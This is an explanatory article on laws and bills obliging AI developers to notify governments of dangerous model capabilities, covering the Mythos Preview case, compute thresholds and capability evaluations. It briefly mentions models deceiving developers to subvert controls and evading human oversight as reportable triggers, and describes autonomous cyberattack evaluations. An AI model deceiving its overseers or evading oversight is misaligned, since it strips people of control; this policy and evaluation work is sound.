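# Duties to notify governments of dangerous AI capabilities before any harm occurs

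## What a capability notification is and how it differs from an incident report

A capability notification is a report in which an AI developer tells a government what a model can do, or will probably be able to do, before the model has hurt anyone. A developer files an incident report because something has already happened, such as a theft, a loss of control or an injury. Governments have long collected incident reports in aviation, medicine and computer security. Duties to report an AI model's capabilities date only from 2023, and US federal versions have so far been short-lived, voluntary or merely proposed.

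On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives as examples a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it, and a chain of Linux kernel flaws that gave an ordinary user complete control of a computer. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software and that the new one had found thousands. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations (Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026) so that they could repair their own software. It reported flaws to the maintainers of the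 affected software and mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials, though its announcement described no attack or victim.

In the United States, Anthropic had to tell almost nobody. The country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning of such problems, according to Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. California did have a frontier AI law in force, SB 53, whose text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires developers to report certain incidents, but there had been no incident. It also requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its own website when it deploys a new model, whereas the EU AI Act requires disclosures directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The closest SB 53 comes to a capability notification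 is a summary of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the developer sends to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. On the three-month schedule, a discovery made the day after a filing might not be reported for almost three months.

### The seven parts of a duty

Any duty to notify has seven parts: coverage (who owes the report), trigger, knowledge standard, clock, content, recipient and consequence. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The bill has all seven parts, which makes it convenient for working through the Mythos case. It is not law, but this analysis assumes that it was in April, with its regulations in place.

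Coverage usually depends on size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, which the state laws define as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. California reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Moran's bill instead has the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds and designate the models and developers that meet them. The Secretary cannot designate by name a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, so in a case like Mythos, the thresholds would have to cover the model by description.

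The trigger is the fact that creates the duty to notify. One trigger in the bill is a capability that "could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could seriously endanger national security or the public. The bill mentions chaining vulnerabilities, as Mythos Preview did in the Linux kernel. A parallel trigger covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and refers to uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their other tools. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides very little uplift.

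Other laws describe the danger as a risk rather than a capability. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and by one of several listed routes. New York's definition is identical, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The cyberattack route covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, this could exclude a model that hands a working exploit to a human criminal, which is one of the more obvious ways to misuse Mythos Preview. The EU AI Act uses a separate term, systemic risk, for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

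Moran's bill applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". Developers learn about dangerous capabilities through capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous task, and through red-teaming, in which testers make structured attempts to bring out dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic had evaluation scores and weeks of hands-on work by its security researchers, but it is still hard to say when it "knew". It might have been at the first working exploit, when a human expert confirmed one, or when the count reached the thousands. A standard of actual knowledge favours the later dates, while "reasonably believes" favours an earlier one. The phrase "has occurred" does not help settle the date, because a capability, unlike a theft, does not occur on a particular day.

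The bill allows seven days from that moment to give notice. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so notice would probably have been due in March, before the public knew anything. If the seven days were counted from release instead, the duty would not have covered this period or the developer's own use of the model inside the company.

Under the bill, the report would describe the capability, give the date of discovery, and set out any suspected implications for national security and, where applicable, any known "system vulnerability". Read broadly, that last item could cover thousands of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic faced the same problem with public disclosure and published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a document that let a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. A notice could likewise leave out the individual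 flaws and still give officials most of what they need in the first week.

The report goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who may share it with other agencies, including the intelligence services, and must inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if it shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Anthropic's messages to software maintainers would not have satisfied this duty. A maintainer learns from such a message that OpenBSD has a flaw, but not how many more flaws the same model could find elsewhere.

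Under the bill, a developer that failed to report would risk a civil penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. Agencies could use a developer's report to respond to or prevent a risk, but not to regulate the developer or punish it for anything except breaking the reporting rules. The bill contains no express power to delay a release. If officials had received a notice about Mythos Preview in March, they could have hardened government systems and warned banks or hospitals, but they could not have relied on the bill to stop Anthropic from selling the model.

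### Capabilities and events

SB 53 would apply in full if an intruder copied the weights of Mythos Preview (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and used them to shut down a hospital network, and patients died. The deaths would make the theft a "critical safety incident", which the developer would have to report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for an ordinary report, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the intruder took the weights but hurt nobody, the theft would not meet California's definition, which requires that unauthorised access result in death or bodily injury.

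Incident reports concern events, some of which cause no harm. Incidents under SB 53 include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Moran's bill covers near misses, where only luck prevented the damage, and some attempted thefts of weights. Investigators can date these events and ask what failed. A capability, by contrast, is present from some point in training whether or not anyone looks for it, and the developer finds it by testing. Under a duty triggered by capabilities, a company that tests less will therefore have less to report.

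The bill's title obscures this difference because it uses "incident" for everything. The triggers for evading human oversight and for stolen weights mostly concern events, while those for cyber operations and weapons concern capabilities. Evidence that a model has demonstrated, unprompted, an ability to speed up or automate AI research is also a trigger, and it falls between the two. A press release from Moran's office presented the bill as a way to learn "when something goes wrong", although it also lists dangerous capabilities among the things developers would report. In the case of Mythos Preview, nothing had gone wrong, and the concern arose because the model worked.

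### The case for and against early notice

The main argument for early notice is that the developer knows first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon or leave society exposed if they wait, while the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. A notice eases this dilemma by giving the government evidence without committing it to a rule. Defenders also need time. When Anthropic announced its results, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so anyone else with a similar model would have had thousands of flaws to exploit. A developer also can't count on staying ahead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues 2023) notes that other groups commonly reproduce or improve on new results within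 one to two years, and that thieves can take a model before its release. It also gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared only with approved researchers in 2023, whose weights users posted online within a week.

One objection to requiring capability notifications is that the evidence is often poor when notice is given. *Project Glasswing* reported thousands of severe vulnerabilities, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had not yet said how many had been validated, and a company announcing a powerful product has commercial reasons to make it sound powerful. Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities, since nobody can try every task a general-purpose model might perform. Anderljung and colleagues favour reporting requirements but warn that badly aimed regulation could hamper safety research and strengthen the largest companies. A government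 file on which models can break which software would also be worth stealing, so they recommend collecting only what is clearly necessary and showing it to few people. Anthropic talked to officials without any federal law requiring it, but it chose when to do so and how much detail to give, and another developer could choose to say nothing. The burden of regulation and the risk of leaks seem mostly to be reasons to keep notices short and store them carefully, but weak evidence is harder to fix through the wording of a duty.

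### Where the idea came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* is an early statement of the thinking behind these duties. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, both during development and after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Rules therefore had to cover models that could be dangerous, because many precautions only make sense before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper suggests initially identifying such models by a very large amount of training compute, which a footnote puts at 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time.

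The paper set out several ways for regulators to learn about AI development, namely voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. It did not work out a capability notification in as much detail as Moran's bill. In discussing enforcement, its example of something companies might have to report proactively was an accident above a certain severity, which is an incident report. A year later, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) opened *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a voluntary federal reporting hub, by asking whom a laboratory would tell if it found a new dangerous capability.

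President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the Commerce Department, but his successor rescinded it. The order that replaced it in this area, printed in full in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary framework and disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. None of the mandatory federal proposals had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules. Illinois will join California and New York in imposing similar requirements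 at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Training, or planning to train, a model above a compute threshold | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a compute threshold | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute above a threshold set by decree | Ministry of Science and ICT |
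| California SB 53 | The calendar: periodic summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The calendar: quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The DIGIT office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Illinois state authorities |
| NIST testing agreements (voluntary) | A major new model | NIST |
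| US Executive Order 14409 (2026, voluntary) | The developer's choice to submit a model for assessment of its cyber capabilities | Federal government; the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model qualifies |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | A dangerous capability that the developer knows of or reasonably believes in | Secretary of Commerce |

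## Computing power as the trigger

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a government that wants notice before or during training needs a trigger that developers can calculate in advance. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. In the EU, crossing a compute threshold triggers the duty to notify. In California, the threshold only determines which companies the law covers, and those companies report on a set schedule.

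*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute as the trigger. Training a leading model often takes tens of thousands of chips, so companies carefully estimate the compute they need before they commit the money. Measuring compute costs little, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting training compute to avoid a threshold generally produces a worse model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making it much less useful. Runs that use more compute are also more expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip time for the final run at an optimistic rental price. A high threshold therefore exempts most start-ups and universities.

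Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts its data) tends to fall as its training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these three correlations is perfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but supports using it because it is relatively easy to measure.

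### Counting the operations

For language models of the current kind, a standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Active parameters are the ones that process any given token, since some models send each token through only part of the network. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, and then in about four more operations as the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust it.

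For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion), the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the US threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, so it understates training on very long documents. It overstates the total if someone counts all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The biggest problem is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and the training algorithm rewards the good ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the developer may throw away much of what the model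 writes, so the total can't be estimated from the size of the original dataset. A developer can instead calculate it from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach, and their running time. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25.

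Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model now uses another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The total comes to 1.06 × 10^26, just over the US threshold. If the developer trained on every token the model generated, at roughly eight operations per parameter per token, those additional operations would cover about 22 trillion tokens, more than the model was originally trained on.

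The model crosses the US line only if the law counts this later training. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the example is a frontier model there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, has nearly the same wording. New York's RAISE Act probably counts the same way, since *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it as quite similar to SB 53 apart from its faster incident reports and more detailed safety frameworks. Executive Order 14110 gave a number of operations and left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts pre-training (the initial large run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, provided that they come before deployment and are intended to improve the model. The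 EU's rule does not affect the example, which was already over 10^25.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model too many times to keep measuring the compute, and that fine-tuning is too small to matter, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. The last reason is now weaker. A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that fine-tuning takes 10 to 20% of the whole training budget, with many observers expecting more. In the example above, fine-tuning takes 66%, all of which a pre-training count would miss.

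Counting everything has its own difficulties. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether it should count an experimental technique that added nothing. They also ask what happens when a deployed model keeps learning from its users. Different states could answer these questions differently, and the answers matter most for models near the threshold. The example model exceeds 10^26 by only 6 × 10^24 operations, so it would no longer count as a frontier model if its developer could exclude 6% of the total as failed experiments.

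The EU also has a lower threshold. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations can count as a general-purpose model if it is functionally general. This threshold is unrelated to the American one of the same size, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

| Threshold (operations) | Law | Effect of crossing it |
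|---|---|---|
| 10^23, mainly biological sequence data | US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Report to the Department of Commerce |
| 10^23, general-purpose models | EU AI Act, through guidelines | Ordinary duties such as documentation, with no systemic-risk notice |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and notice to the European Commission |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Report to the Department of Commerce |
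| 10^26 | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 from January 2027 | The company becomes a frontier developer, and large ones owe risk-assessment summaries |
| 10^26 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company becomes a frontier developer, with heavier duties by revenue and spending |

### How well compute tracks capability

A test by Epoch AI gives some idea of how closely training compute tracks benchmark scores. Its researchers estimated the compute of several language models from their scores alone, leaving out each model in turn, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 operations, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. Compute can therefore distinguish a 10^23 model from a 10^26 one quite reliably, but it can't rank two models near the same threshold. The test also somewhat overstates how good a proxy compute is, because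 Epoch AI restricted the comparison models to relatively efficient ones and did not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Algorithmic progress further weakens the link between compute and capability over time. Better designs and training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and DeepSeek-v2 may be an example. These gains compound. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, far below a threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress across the field and not evasion by one company, which is fair, but the distinction may not matter to a regulator who misses the model.

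Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is faster. By the formula, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 operations. If the 400-billion-parameter model above generated a trillion of those tokens, a rule that counts synthetic data would add about 8 × 10^23, bringing the total to 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold. That total excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, unless the law adds them.

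Training after the initial run can improve a model far more than the same amount of compute spent on pre-training would. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model pre-trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 or even 7.2 × 10^26. They suggest that regulators set the threshold lower to allow for this, perhaps by a factor of ten, but doubt that such techniques will advance a model by several generations.

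OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made that view even harder to defend. Reinforcement learning had taught it to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it was allowed to think, so part of its capability came from computation at the time of use, which training thresholds don't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Brown worked for the company selling the model, and his comparison can't be taken as an average across tasks. The smaller models are better evidence. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 appeared. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably exceeded 10^25 operations and that o3-mini, given its size, probably did not. If so, European law presumed systemic risk for one model and not for another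 that was about as good at writing code, the skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

Specialised biological models fall far below the general thresholds. AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, and Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology model at 10^25. The 2023 order tried to address this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models, but at Heim and Koessler's prices a run of that size costs roughly $70,000, which many laboratories can afford. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools at all, since researchers have not established scaling laws for them and data quality matters much more.

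### Covering companies instead of models

o3-mini was a small model, but OpenAI was not a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan build on this kind of observation. They argue that the law should cover the companies at the frontier, of which they count five to ten in the United States, and then ask about everything those companies do. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer would owe reports on o3-mini as much as on o1, and nobody would have to count the operations in either.

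A law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend the models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead that a covered company report at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. The company might also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability substantially. Company size would determine only who must report, and the reports themselves would be about capabilities. They could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as hundreds of small models working in parallel or a foreign government stealing a poorly guarded algorithmic secret.

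A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be conspicuous. But if models well behind the frontier become able to help with a biological weapon, a $1 billion test will miss most of the developers of such models, and they concede that they have no very good proposal for that situation. The $70,000 biology model escapes both a spending test and a threshold of 10^26.

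Defenders of compute thresholds answer critics by saying that the thresholds are meant only as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler argue that a model above the threshold should be reported and examined more closely, and that capability evaluations should then determine which precautions it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models for evaluation and reporting. Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though exceeding either figure does not prove that anything is wrong. Similarly, under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold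 may still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

The reply works well when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because its developer only has to fill in a form and perhaps run some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse for a notification duty, because a government that never hears of the model can't apply the second, more careful test. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by classifying a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, whatever its compute, but it has to know about the model first.

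The newer American laws combine the two approaches. SB 53 combines its compute threshold with the revenue test for large developers, and Kodama and Chen note that a company comes under the law as soon as it begins training a model of that size. The FRONTIER Act adds spending on AI development to the revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such designs a sensible intermediate step. A company that crosses the threshold once is then covered, but its smaller models are covered only where particular duties extend to them. SB 53's summaries, for instance, concern the internal use of frontier models, so a distilled model below 10^26 operations could still fall outside them.

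### How many models cross the lines, and who moves them

A compute threshold also stops being useful if nearly every model exceeds it. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that two exceeded 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Few developers publish these figures, so public counts always involve some guesswork.

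Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and the number of models, and varies the main assumptions to get a range.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
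| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

These are cumulative totals of notable public models, and they count all versions built on one training run as a single model. A law that required a notice for every version would produce more notices. Even without those, the median path implies nearly 70 new models a year between 2027 and 2030, or more than one a week. A well-staffed office could read that many notices, but it could not investigate each one closely. Many models will pass the EU's lower threshold sooner. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Growth at 10^23 is a rough precedent, since according to Epoch AI, two models had passed that level in 2020 and developers released more than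 40 in 2023 alone.

So thresholds have to move, but it isn't obvious which way. Heim and Koessler list efficiency gains as a reason to lower them, because the same danger then needs fewer operations. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise them. The amount of computation that a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a $70 million run would cost under $9 million in a little over six years, and the threshold would cover much smaller companies. There could also be reason to raise thresholds if models that once looked worrying turn out to be harmless, or if defences improve. Efficiency gains also complicate the case for lowering thresholds, because they let more people build models of a given capability, and a lower threshold would then cover still more small developers.

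The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for amending the threshold, which it can do by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself. Article 51 requires it to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding, since cheaper hardware changes who can afford 10^25 operations but not what those operations can produce. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on press reports of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments that took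 effect on 27 July 2026 left the existing duties for general-purpose models in force.

American arrangements for updating the thresholds vary more. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold after a review every two years, but never lower it. The official could therefore adjust for the growing number of models, but not for the growing power of small ones.

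Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models would meet that threshold in 2030, which would be far easier to examine than 70. But a model that was still just as dangerous could stop being covered by the law because a competitor had built a bigger one. A developer would also need to know its competitors' training compute, which they usually keep secret, to work out whether it had to notify the government.

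## Measured capability as the trigger

To measure a model's capability, a developer defines a threat, chooses tests that stand in for it, tries to bring out the model's full ability, compares the results with what people can do without the model, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A duty triggered by capability depends on that last step, which usually involves a good deal of judgement.

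Many companies already use measured capability as a trigger in their own safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both leave large developers to define their own thresholds, so two companies with equally capable models can reach different findings.

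### The five steps in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, sets out each step for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment without human help.

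OpenAI can't ask a novice to make a pathogen, so it tests for what it thinks holds novices back. It hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how people pick up through practice and rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory technique and failed experiments.

Elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full ability, is difficult here because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions. The raw score counts a refusal as wrong even if the model knows the answer, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct. It compares the results with human experts' scores, in most cases with roughly the level that the top fifth of experts reached.

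| Test | Expert comparison | Astra, raw score | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the experts on three of the four tests, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which added the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols are saturated, meaning that models now score too high on them to be compared. Of the other two tests, Astra passed one and failed one. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

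OpenAI used four tests of biological design for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, the model had to predict how mutations would change the function of a human protein. Astra's best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It also retired an older test after finding that some interim versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a software setting.

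A company can also move its threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, objects that the novel-weapons threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors. Replacing the scarcest experts is harder than that, so a model could now stay below a threshold it would once have crossed. A law that relied on companies' own thresholds would change whenever the companies revised them.

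### From test scores to laboratory work

A novice who gets good answers about laboratory work might still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

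Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but only nine people finished, which is too few to show whether the models helped a little.

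The models' errors and the novices' difficulty getting accurate answers may partly explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. In the chat logs, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

On 17 July 2025, in the middle of the trial, OpenAI decided to treat a new product as High in biology and announced this in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, since a precaution needs less evidence than a finding that novices succeed more often. But a government that received a notice that summer would have waited until February 2026 for the trial's results, which would have neither confirmed the warning nor ruled it out. They also provide little evidence about Astra, which came out a year after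 the trial. If a notification duty required this kind of evidence, governments would receive the notice long after the model's release.

### Attacks on networks and software

Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the steps and let testers score partial progress.

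AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. Because there were only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

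The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which an official deciding whether to warn a bank would want to know.

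AISI then tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A notice based on the April results would have been out of date by May, even though the model's name had not changed.

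A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI thought that exposure to the answers during training might have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

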